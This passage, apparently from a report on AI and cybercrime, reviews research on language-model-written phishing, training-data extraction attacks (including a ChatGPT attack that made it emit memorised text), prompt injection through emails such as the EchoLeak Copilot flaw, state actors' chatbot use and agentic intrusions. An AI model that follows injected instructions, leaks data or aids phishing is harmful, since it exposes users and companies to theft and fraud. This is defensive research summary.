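SC Media reported that the emails drafted by GPT-3 "significantly outperformed" the manual ones in two of the three exercises and lost narrowly in the other. It also quoted a team member who said that personalised emails reached up to 60% clicks in the first exercise. That was three of only five recipients, all of whom the team had chosen because they were likely to click. The team had no comparable result for manual emails, because those had done too poorly in the first round for it to send a second.

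The first round gives better evidence, but it compares people working alone with people who had a model. Lim and colleagues called GPT-3's initial drafts "impressive but unreliable". One draft cited the correct Singaporean privacy law but set a deadline in 2018, which could have made the recipient suspicious. The experiment supports the claim that GPT-3 could help a professional team write phishing emails and save the team time. It did not test whether the model could run a campaign without an editor.

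Security specialist Bruce Schneier, commenting on the trial in *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing* (2021), argued that the real risk was that a model could produce such emails at a much greater scale, rather than their quality. His forecast was sound, but the trial could not confirm it because its human editors limited the scale.

The team also tried to detect the generated text. Human writers used words outside the model's 100 most likely predictions 7.23 times as often as GPT-3 did, but only 2.88 times as often as a retrained GPT-2 did. Retraining weakened this signal, as it had in 2019. Lim and colleagues called the available detectors brittle.

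Two later studies examined the generated text without testing it on recipients. Karanjai (2022), in *Targeted Phishing Campaigns using Large Scale Language Models*, generated 100 samples each with several systems, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and the new ChatGPT. The printed examples ask students to fill in a course survey. GPT-2's version left the word "NUMBER" where the deadline should be, while GPT-3's was a usable letter. According to the abstract, the emails had a high success rate in tricking people, but the paper reports no trial with people. Karanjai also found that the emails passed Gmail's and Outlook's filters when they came from a legitimate account. This was probably due more to the account than to the writing, since even the unconvincing emails from older text generators got through.

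Andrew Patel of the Finnish security company WithSecure recalled in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 2.25.23* (2023) starting to experiment with GPT-3 about a month before ChatGPT appeared. In *Creatively malicious prompt engineering*, Patel and Sattler (2023) had the model write phishing emails, harassment, fake news and social media posts that make a scam look legitimate. It could produce a whole email conversation suitable for a targeted attack and imitate a particular person's style. It could also write plausible articles about events missing from its training data if the user supplied the facts.

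Patel and Sattler judged the writing, so their experiments show what GPT-3 could produce but not how many people would have believed it. They did not measure how much time an attacker would save or compare the results with an experienced fraudster's work. A trial with both a control group and human experts came only later, when Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

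### Misuse on OpenAI's service

The service let OpenAI see how people used its model, which it had never been able to do with GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. The company had prepared for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, but some of the misuse it found was much more ordinary, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had also limited the length of generated texts because it feared long propaganda articles, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

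The company did not break down the hundreds of cases, so the figure cannot show how many involved phishing, how many caused harm or how many other cases the company missed. It does show that low activity on the forums in 2020 was a poor predictor of what people would do once they had easy access to a better model.

Musser used a cost model to estimate how much such monitoring could achieve, assuming that a banned propagandist loses between half an hour and two hours of work setting up a new account. If the provider has less than a 0.1% chance of catching each output, the bans hardly matter. At 10%, they cost so much that the propagandist does better to go back to human writers. In between, monitoring can add costs of up to about $1 million to $3.5 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, depending on how good the language model is. But if the propagandist can switch to a downloadable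 open model that performs 90% as well, monitoring can add less than $250,000.

Meanwhile, OpenAI made GPT-3 easier to steer by training a version called InstructGPT to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original, partly because it stayed on task. Brown and colleagues had expected this kind of reliability to attract attackers too. By March 2022 OpenAI was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list, and people in supported countries could sign up and start using the models almost immediately.

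## Since 2020: data taken out of the models themselves

OpenAI's 2019 list of feared uses did not include leaks from the model itself. In December 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that GPT-2 had memorised parts of its training data word for word, and that anyone who could query the model could recover some of them. The team came from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities.

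Many specialists had thought this unlikely because they associated memorisation with overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. GPT-2 showed little overfitting: its error was only about 10% lower on training text than on unseen text. But that figure is an average, and a model can memorise a few passages without changing the average much.

### k-eidetic memorisation

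Every language model has to memorise something, such as how to spell words. To separate this from a leak, Carlini and colleagues defined *k*-eidetic memorisation. A model has *k*-eidetically memorised a piece of text if two conditions hold:

- some opening text makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation;
- it appears in at most *k* of the training examples.

For GPT-2, one example is one web page. A city's postcode may appear on thousands of pages, so *k* is large and memorizing it harms nobody. A private person's telephone number may appear on only one page, so *k* is 1. The definition counts pages, not occurrences, so a number printed 50 times on one page still has a *k* of 1.

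The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages and used statistical measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised. They searched the web for each one by hand. OpenAI, which had never published the full training data, then checked whether three-word sequences from the passages occurred close together in it.

This confirmed 604 different memorised passages. Most were news, error logs, software licences and similar material, but 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The 604 passages are a third of those the team checked and 0.1% of those it generated. The true number must be higher, because nobody checked the other 598,200.

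The immediate harm was small because GPT-2's training text came from the public web, where an attacker could have found the same details with a search engine. OpenAI's Codex researchers later treated secrets in public code as already compromised for a similar reason.

The finding mattered because the same technique would work on a model trained on private text, and Google was already training Gmail's autocomplete on private emails. Even public facts can do harm when a model repeats them. GPT-2 wrote a news story that blamed a real murder on a victim of a different shooting. It also reproduced pages that their owners had since taken down. A leak from Brackwell's customer-service model would be a real loss because it would expose old company correspondence that a stranger could not find elsewhere.

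### Model size and repetition

Carlini and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 models could reproduce web links that were repeated many times on one page of their training data. The largest model could reproduce every link that occurred at least 33 times, the medium-sized model about half of these, and the smallest none. These results come from a single page with one kind of link, so 33 is not a general threshold.

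*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the same effects on a much larger scale. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by this test. Within a family of models, the larger ones memorised two to five times as much as the smaller ones.

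Larger models' better guessing explains only a small part of the result. The team tested this by giving the same passages to GPT-2, which had learned from different data. On a sample chosen to include many repeated passages, GPT-2 completed about 6% correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

GPT-J also completed more of the sample when given longer openings, rising from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450. An attacker who already has most of a document can therefore extract the rest more easily than one who has only the first line.

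Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, could test causes more directly because they trained the models themselves. They inserted invented biographies and other texts into the training data between 0 and 256 times. When an 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the details could extract missing ones with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a larger body of training text, so a password that appears once is at greater risk in a small collection, such as Brackwell's correspondence, than in one the size of the web.

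### ChatGPT in 2023

By 2023 most people used models that developers had further trained to behave as helpful assistants, and these seemed to leak very little training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried an ordinary extraction technique on the model behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long copied sequences, a lower rate than for any other model they tested.

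The team then found an unusual kind of request that made the model stop behaving like an assistant and emit training text about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, for $200 in fees. Of the outputs they tested for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details of real people. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, so the figure does not apply to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

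OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the outputs with 9 terabytes of public web text. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, twice the longest accidental overlap they had found in new news articles. This threshold made false matches unlikely, but the comparison missed any training data outside their collection. They extrapolated that an attacker with more money might recover about a gigabyte, a much less certain figure than the 10,000 passages.

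Nasr and colleagues also went back to GPT-2 and, with automatic checking, found 165,628 different memorised 50-token sequences in a billion tokens of output. This number is not directly comparable with the 604 passages found in 2020, because a long passage contains many overlapping sequences. But it supports their view that the earlier technique was already extracting far more memorised text than anyone could check by hand.

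The researchers told OpenAI about the ChatGPT attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They knew of no other commercial model it worked on. The attack showed that training the model to be a good assistant had hidden what it had memorised without removing it.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some newer models memorise less than older ones. According to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 models reproduced long training passages at a much lower rate than the company's earlier models. Google also found no personal information in the memorised outputs, even with a detection tool that tends to give too many false positives. But it tested only a sample of its own training data, which outsiders can't inspect. Near-copies were also much more common relative to exact copies than in earlier models, so a test that counts only exact copies would miss most of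 what Gemma 3 memorised.

Commercial safeguards have not fully prevented the extraction of training data either. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering long passages of copyrighted books from four companies' models. The amount recovered varied widely between books and models.

Estimates of how much training data models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The figure depends heavily on what researchers count as memorised, because a capable model can complete a common phrase correctly without having seen the page it comes from. To account for this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written too late to be in it. When the model had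 to supply only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the old passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about 24% of the apparent leaks were good predictions rather than memorised text.

Cooper and colleagues also found book passages that a model had clearly memorized but was very unlikely to produce. The model assigned them far higher probability than comparable text outside its training data, yet the chance of producing one could be 1 in 10²¹ or lower. At those odds, an attacker making a billion attempts a second would wait about 30,000 years. Such a passage may matter in a copyright case, but an attacker could not practically obtain it by querying the model. The researchers want to reserve the term "extractable" for text that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries.

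*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often three models with public training data leak it when nobody is attacking them. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. When the models were attacked with the openings of training documents, the rate was between 0.14% and 0.52%. With no prompt at all, the models generally copied about as much as under attack, but mostly licences, code and templates. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to stumble on somebody's address, though the models were not commercial chat assistants and the prompts were not real users' questions.

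Models still leak more personal data when they are larger and when the data occurs more often in training. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Privacy of LLMs* by searching models' outputs for email addresses and telephone numbers and checking them against a collection of real company emails in the training data.

### Removing duplicates and personal details

The defence with the fewest drawbacks is to remove repeated text before training. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence that occurred 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model trained on data without long duplicates emitted about one-twentieth as much training text as a model trained with the duplicates left in. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes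 Language Models Better* (2021) reported that removing duplicates did not harm model quality overall, sometimes improved the model's predictions, and made training faster.

But the method that Kandpal and colleagues tested removed only repeated stretches of at least 50 tokens. Suppose a Brackwell customer writes 60 different letters of complaint and puts the same address at the foot of each. The address is probably shorter than 50 tokens, so all 60 copies would stay in the training data. A lower limit would remove them, but also many ordinary phrases. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that models memorised some passages with only a few copies, so removing duplicates reduces leaks but does not prevent all of them.

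Developers can also filter out personal details. Google did this for its first Gemma models, but *Gemma* (2024) reported that the models still memorised some data that might be personal. Filters miss details in unusual formats, and some models, such as those for hospitals, need personal details to work.

Deleting one person's data from a training set can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 and newer models on text containing real email addresses, each occurring once. When they removed some addresses and trained again, the model memorised others that it had not leaked before. Adding addresses could increase memorisation of others by up to about 7.5 times.

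The researchers identified 177 addresses that became recoverable only later in training, after the model had seen similar ones. When they removed the later text that shared names with those addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 stopped leaking.

This complicates a recommendation by Wei and colleagues to place sensitive text early in training. They found that a model forgot such text if it appeared only in the first quarter of training. Early placement may work if training then ends, but a company that keeps training the model on new customer records could bring old details back. A privacy test of the original model would not reveal this.

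### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to each update. The aim is that the finished model would be almost as likely to come out the same if that example had been missing. For any two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible models:

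Pr[training on *D* gives a model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on *D′* gives a model in *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy from the start, using an ε of 2. Since e² is about 7.4, including a particular example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a δ of roughly one in ten billion. *VaultGemma* (2025) reported no detectable memorisation in a test on about a million training samples.

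The price was a much weaker model. Its scores, in per cent, were closer to those of GPT-2 than to those of an ordinary Google model of the same size:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimated the gap at roughly five years of progress. The guarantee also covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately. It protects a secret well if only one sequence contains it, but the protection weakens with every further sequence that does, so the customer with 60 letters would again be less protected than the others.

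A company could save money by taking an ordinary model and applying differential privacy only when training it further on its own data. This leaves anything the model memorised earlier unprotected, and can also make what the model writes about the new data less reliable. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J further on Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same subjects. For articles on recent AI products, the sources supported 37.7% of its statements after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with the stricter ε of 8. The figure was 32.9% before this training, so under the stricter setting the model had learned essentially nothing reliable about the products.

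The researchers stress that the private models wrote false facts in place of those they had failed to learn. The differences were modest, and the difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, though human raters saw the same tendency. For Brackwell, a model that protects a customer's address by inventing a different one improves privacy but works poorly as a customer-service agent.

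### Assistants with access to private data

GPT-2 and GPT-3 on their own could not leak a user's current email or files. They could reproduce only what they had memorised in training or what was in the prompt.

Outsiders gained a new way to steal data when companies connected models to mailboxes, document stores and the web. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read messages from strangers, and the model receives those messages as text alongside its user's request. Nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. An outsider can therefore put instructions in a message for the model to follow, a technique that the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. At that time the usual result was an embarrassing reply from a chatbot, but an assistant with access to private data can be made to send that data to the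 attacker.

In June 2025, Microsoft published a security advisory about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. The security company Aim Security had discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could pass confidential material to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw potentially exposed everything the employee's Copilot could open, including mail, stored documents and Teams conversations.

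Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product could leak data, but it doesn't show that anyone stole data this way.

An attack like this is more useful to a thief than extracting training data because it can yield current documents from a chosen company, whereas Carlini, Nasr and their colleagues mostly had to take whatever the model produced. Removing duplicates from the training data or training with differential privacy would not prevent such an attack, since the stolen data was never in the model's parameters. The provider can block a particular route by changing the software around the model, whereas removing a memorised address may require retraining the model.

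Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully preventable, because language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions and use filters to detect them, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through.

It is safer to limit what a deceived assistant can do. Willison argued in 2025 that the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Brackwell could let its assistant read customers' emails but stop it from contacting outside addresses, or require an employee to approve each message's text and recipient. Either measure would make the assistant less convenient. Approval also protects the company only if employees read what they approve, and someone who confirms 200 harmless messages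 a day may well confirm a harmful one too.

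## 2023 and 2024: chatbots as assistants to attackers

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, let anyone use a language model through a chat window, without programming or writing examples for it to follow. It gained more than 100 million users in two months, according to Heiding and colleagues. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a public service with an easy interface could let unskilled attackers generate synthetic text. GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed in March 2023.

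The chat format suited the routine work of a gang like the one that robs Brackwell. Someone who could barely program could ask for a short script, run it, paste in the error message and ask for a fix. The same person could use the model to write to the accounts department in English and to a supplier in Polish. If the clerk replied with a question, the model could help answer it.

Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters (2025) that they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and write believable replies to victims' questions. OpenAI had already written in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, which Reuters quotes, that the model was useful for "some subtasks of social engineering", such as drafting phishing emails. One tester had used it to write targeted emails to a company's employees.

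### The disclosures of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft had recognised activity from computer systems it associated with known attackers and told OpenAI, which closed the accounts. The companies described the groups' requests in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

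| Group | Linked to | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Background on satellite communications and radar, help with basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Experts and institutes working on defence, explanations of published software flaws, text probably meant for phishing |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps | Phishing emails, help with app and web code, ways to avoid detection |
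| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, translation, help with steps that follow a break-in |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Public information on intelligence agencies, translation of technical papers, correction of code, ways to hide running programs |

Most of these requests concerned research, writing and routine programming. Some had no obvious connection to a particular attack, and Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine. Only a few requests concerned the later stages of an attack, such as staying hidden or working inside a network after getting in. When Salmon Typhoon asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

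Microsoft and OpenAI both thought the groups had gained little. Microsoft wrote that the groups were using AI as "another productivity tool". It had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and no particularly new methods of attack. OpenAI said its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what people could already do with public tools that didn't use AI. It said this matched its earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts.

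The disclosures confirmed that advanced persistent threats used language models, which had been an open question since 2019. A provider had directly observed requests from five such groups.

But the companies could see only part of the activity. Microsoft tracked more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them state groups, and described the five groups as a sample. Attackers' requests are also a poor measure of how much the chatbots helped them. If Emerald Sleet's staff saved two hours writing a phishing email but sent it to the same expert they would have targeted anyway, the victim would have noticed no difference. OpenAI was judging its own product, so controlled tests were needed to check its conclusion.

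### Meta's test of people with a chatbot

Meta's July 2024 trial, part of *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, was the most direct test of the period. Its 62 participants each spent an hour attacking one practice machine without Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model, and an hour attacking another with it. The model ran without content moderation. Each attack had four steps: finding what services the machine ran, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full control.

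With the model, novices completed 22% more steps and took about nine minutes less per step. Experts completed 6% fewer steps and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished all four steps in either hour.

With 31 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the trial could distinguish only a large effect from chance. It is therefore good evidence that Llama 3 did not turn novices into competent intruders within an hour, but weak evidence against a moderate benefit, so the 22% difference may have been real.

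The design could have distorted the result in either direction. Meta randomly varied which machine people attacked first, so any difference in difficulty should have averaged out, but practice in the first hour could still have made the model look more helpful. Some sessions ran late, which put people under time pressure, and some participants hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers. Both problems could have made the model look less helpful. The novices were Meta employees who could already use a Linux terminal, so the trial can't show what a complete beginner would have gained.

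Participants had to copy text between the chat window and the machine they were using, because the model had no access to that machine. One participant said the model was good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits. Access to a model made a large difference in the 2026 trial by Yu and colleagues, where participants had a coding agent, Claude Code, and much more time.

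### Llama 3 on its own

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a cyber-attack on its own. In a simplified simulation of a ransomware attack, the model controlled one computer and tried to break into a Windows server with known weaknesses. Over 85 runs, it was good at finding the server's open services and sometimes identified a weakness, but it never exploited one successfully. It also showed no ability to keep access or do anything further on the network.

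*CYBERSECEVAL 3* concluded that the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 was low. That was fair for the setup Meta had tried, which used fairly simple scaffolding (the software around the model). The paper also mentions Naptime, a Google project that improved models' scores on Meta's previous set of tests by up to 20 times, mainly by giving them better tools and a better way of working through a problem. Meta acknowledged that a skilled attacker who spent more time on Llama 3's scaffolding might do better.

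Richard Fang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could sometimes exploit known vulnerabilities. The security researcher Chris Rohlf argued that it might have been applying exploits that others had already published. If so, the model would save an attacker the trouble of finding and adapting an exploit, but would not help with a flaw that had no existing exploit. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Fang and colleagues withheld their test set, along with their prompts, for ethical reasons.

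Meta also tested phishing, but with other language models playing the victims. Four people rated a sample of the conversations for persuasiveness from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90 and Llama 3 405B 2.62, both close to the middle. Tests with simulated victims are cheap and easy to repeat, but the simulations may not behave like a busy employee, so trials on real recipients are better evidence.

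### From GPT-4's gift cards to automated spear phishing

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent emails to 112 people recruited around a university. The recruits had agreed to receive marketing emails but did not know that the study was about phishing. The emails offered a Starbucks gift card, and the researchers counted how many people clicked on the link. They reported the results as ranges:

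- an existing scam email: 19–28%
- an email written by GPT-4: 30–44%
- an email written by people using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive message credible and relevant: 69–79%
- an email written by GPT-4 with guidance from the V-Triad: 43–81%

GPT-4 alone did better than the old scam but much worse than skilled people. As in the GPT-3 trial in Singapore, the model was most useful to skilled users.

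The 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues gave a different result. The researchers built a tool that used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to search the web for each recipient, compile a profile, and write and send a personal email. They randomly divided 101 people, again recruited around universities, into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

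This result bears directly on the reading bottleneck that Brown and colleagues described in 2020. In this study, the researchers needed about a minute to check an email even if they changed nothing, so checking 10,000 emails that needed no changes would take about 167 hours. Yet the checked emails did hardly any better than the unchecked ones. The tool described the wrong person in 4% of its profiles, but a criminal loses little by sending an email about somebody else's research if the next one works.

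The headline finding that AI performed "on par with human experts" is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people. A measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 72%, so the real difference between the experts and the tool could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. But the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The researchers had calculated in advance that about 100 to 125 people would be enough to detect a large effect such as this one.

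The experts also had a harder task, because they wrote one email about interdisciplinary research posts for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different email for each recipient. The trial therefore compares a good mass email with automated personal ones, and does not show that the tool could beat an expert who had half an hour for each target.

### Larger trials

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested 9,129 employees of a large American university without warning them. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails from the same instructions. The emails appeared to come from inside the university, as if an attacker had already taken over an employee's account.

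Overall, 12.15% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's links and 10.92% on the professional's. The share who entered data was 5.38% for GPT-4 and 4.77% for the professional. GPT-4 had a clear advantage in only one of the three scenarios, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse, where 10.34% clicked on its links, compared with 6.66% on the professional's. Click rates depended far more on the story than on who wrote the email. More than 21% clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, whether GPT-4 or the professional had written it, while fewer than 5% clicked on a job offer.

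These percentages are precise because the trial had thousands of recipients, but the comparison of writers is less reliable because each wrote only three emails. GPT-4 may have written one unusually good message about the eclipse. The researchers had also edited the professional's drafts to match GPT-4's in urgency and personalisation. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 could replace a competent writer in a mass mailing. Fewer than half of those who clicked also entered data, so click counts alone overstate how many passwords an attacker would get.

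In 2025, Reuters and Fred Heiding sent nine phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older American volunteers, and about 11% clicked a link. Reporters had picked the nine from several dozen, as a criminal might. The test did not include emails written by people, so it shows that chatbot-written emails can work on older people, but not that AI made them more effective.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of personalised phishing, tested 7,741 employees of a German university. The software started with only an email address, searched the web for it, summarised the results and wrote an email based on them. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one.

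| Type of email | Number sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by language models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Same for everyone, by a language model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Same for everyone, by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researcher sent only 100 emails, but the lead over the models was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The result may differ from the 2024 tie between experts and AI because the human writer in this trial tailored every email and the software used small open-weight models. An attacker could run these models privately, but they were weaker than the best commercial ones. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

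Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by language models almost tripled the click rate, but the gain may have been nearer to double. Most of the identical emails went to employees about whom the software could find nothing online, while all the personalised emails went to people with some public information. When people with some public information received identical emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and on how much information was public.

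People with the longest profiles clicked less often than those with short ones, and the emails sent to them matched their profiles less closely. When the models had only a few facts, they tended to repeat them, which kept the message specific.

The emails cost less than 3 cents each. Suppose Brackwell's accounts department has ten people who each decide independently, and that the German click rates apply. Identical emails, with a click rate of 4%, would have a 34% chance of getting at least one person to click. Automated personal emails would have a 65% chance, for a total cost of about 30 cents. Hand-written personal emails would have a 94% chance, but would take 70 minutes to write. A gang interested only in Brackwell would do better to write them by hand, but a gang with 5,000 such companies on its list would need more than 5,800 hours to do so, and would probably prefer the software.

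### Reading the click rates

In the trials from 2024 onwards, the click rate for emails written entirely by a model ranged from under 4% to 54%. Most of that variation reflects who received the emails and what they expected. The American recruits of 2024 had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and had signed up to receive targeted emails. The German employees had recently been warned of a coming phishing exercise and sent links to training. Neither group's rate should be applied to Brackwell's staff, and the lower figure in 2026 does not show that models had become worse at phishing.

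Comparisons between randomly assigned groups within one trial are more reliable, because the groups share the same circumstances. Even these come mostly from universities, where emails inviting people to a conference or research project are ordinary. In the trials at the two universities, the emails also bypassed the spam filter. That probably made little difference in Germany, where the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Spam filtering could matter more for a criminal who sends a million messages from a suspicious address.

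### Saved effort or an early stage

By the end of 2024, one of two common readings of this evidence was that chatbots merely saved attackers effort on tasks they could already do. The February disclosures and Meta's human trial supported this reading. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* also said in July 2024 that there was no evidence of AI systems outperforming existing tools and manual techniques at finding and exploiting flaws in real programs of realistic size.

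The other reading was that these were early signs of something larger. Microsoft gave support to both readings, because the same article that called AI a productivity tool also described "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known attackers. People who expected more could point to the gains from Google's better scaffolding, or to how much automated phishing improved within a year. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails in 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. However, the 2023 percentages are all multiples of 25, which suggests they came from very few emails.

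The disagreement was partly about what counts as uplift. Saving time may not increase harm if an attacker does the same amount of work, but the attacker can also use that time for more attacks. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, and less than 3 minutes when they only corrected the tool's work. In 100 hours, a gang could approach about 180 people by hand or more than 2,000 with the tool. If the click rate stays the same, the gang gets more than ten times as many clicks without gaining any new ability. For phishing, the first reading therefore already implied a considerable increase in risk.

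People disagreed about whether a chatbot's failures in the later stages of an attack showed much about how a model with good tools would perform. Meta's 85 failed runs were reassuring to those who read them as a sign of what language models could not do, but others attributed the failures to the use of one model in simple scaffolding and expected them to disappear as both improved. The evidence from 2024 was not enough to settle the disagreement, but the reassuring results became outdated in 2025, when models working as agents began to carry out much of the work of real intrusions.

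## 2025: models begin to carry out attacks

Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* (2025) how attackers' use of language models changed that year. In March, they were still mostly pasting text from chatbot conversations as they tried to build malware and phishing messages. After Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, they used it to produce scripts faster. In September, Klein's team found a group that had Claude Code do most of the work of breaking into networks.

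### From answering to acting

Suppose the gang has taken over the clerk's account at Brackwell and wants to reach the customer database. With a chatbot, a person has to try what the model suggests and type the result back in, as in Meta's 2024 trial. An agent gets the result directly from its scaffolding. If an attempt fails, the agent receives the error message and can try something else. It continues until it reaches the goal, gives up or asks a person what to do.

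Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the change to three developments that had barely begun a year earlier. Models had become good enough at programming and following complex instructions. They could work in a loop with only occasional human input. They could also operate other software, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. For an attacker, that software includes the scanners and password crackers that penetration testers use.

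Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that models had failed most basic security tasks two years earlier and had now begun to beat people in some competitions (hearing record, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). But an intrusion requires many actions to succeed one after another, so a model can be skilled at each of them and still fail overall.

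### Why reliability decides the outcome

Take the 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

chance of success = *pⁿ*

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also use this relationship to calculate how long a chain a model can manage. The number of steps *H* at which its chance of success has fallen to *s* is:

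*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

The table applies both formulas, and adds what happens if the model can try each failed step once more.

| Success per step | 32 steps, no retries | 32 steps, one retry per step | Steps before the chance falls below half, no retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% | 72.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 19.4% | 92.3% | 14 |
| 99% | 72.5% | 99.7% | 69 |

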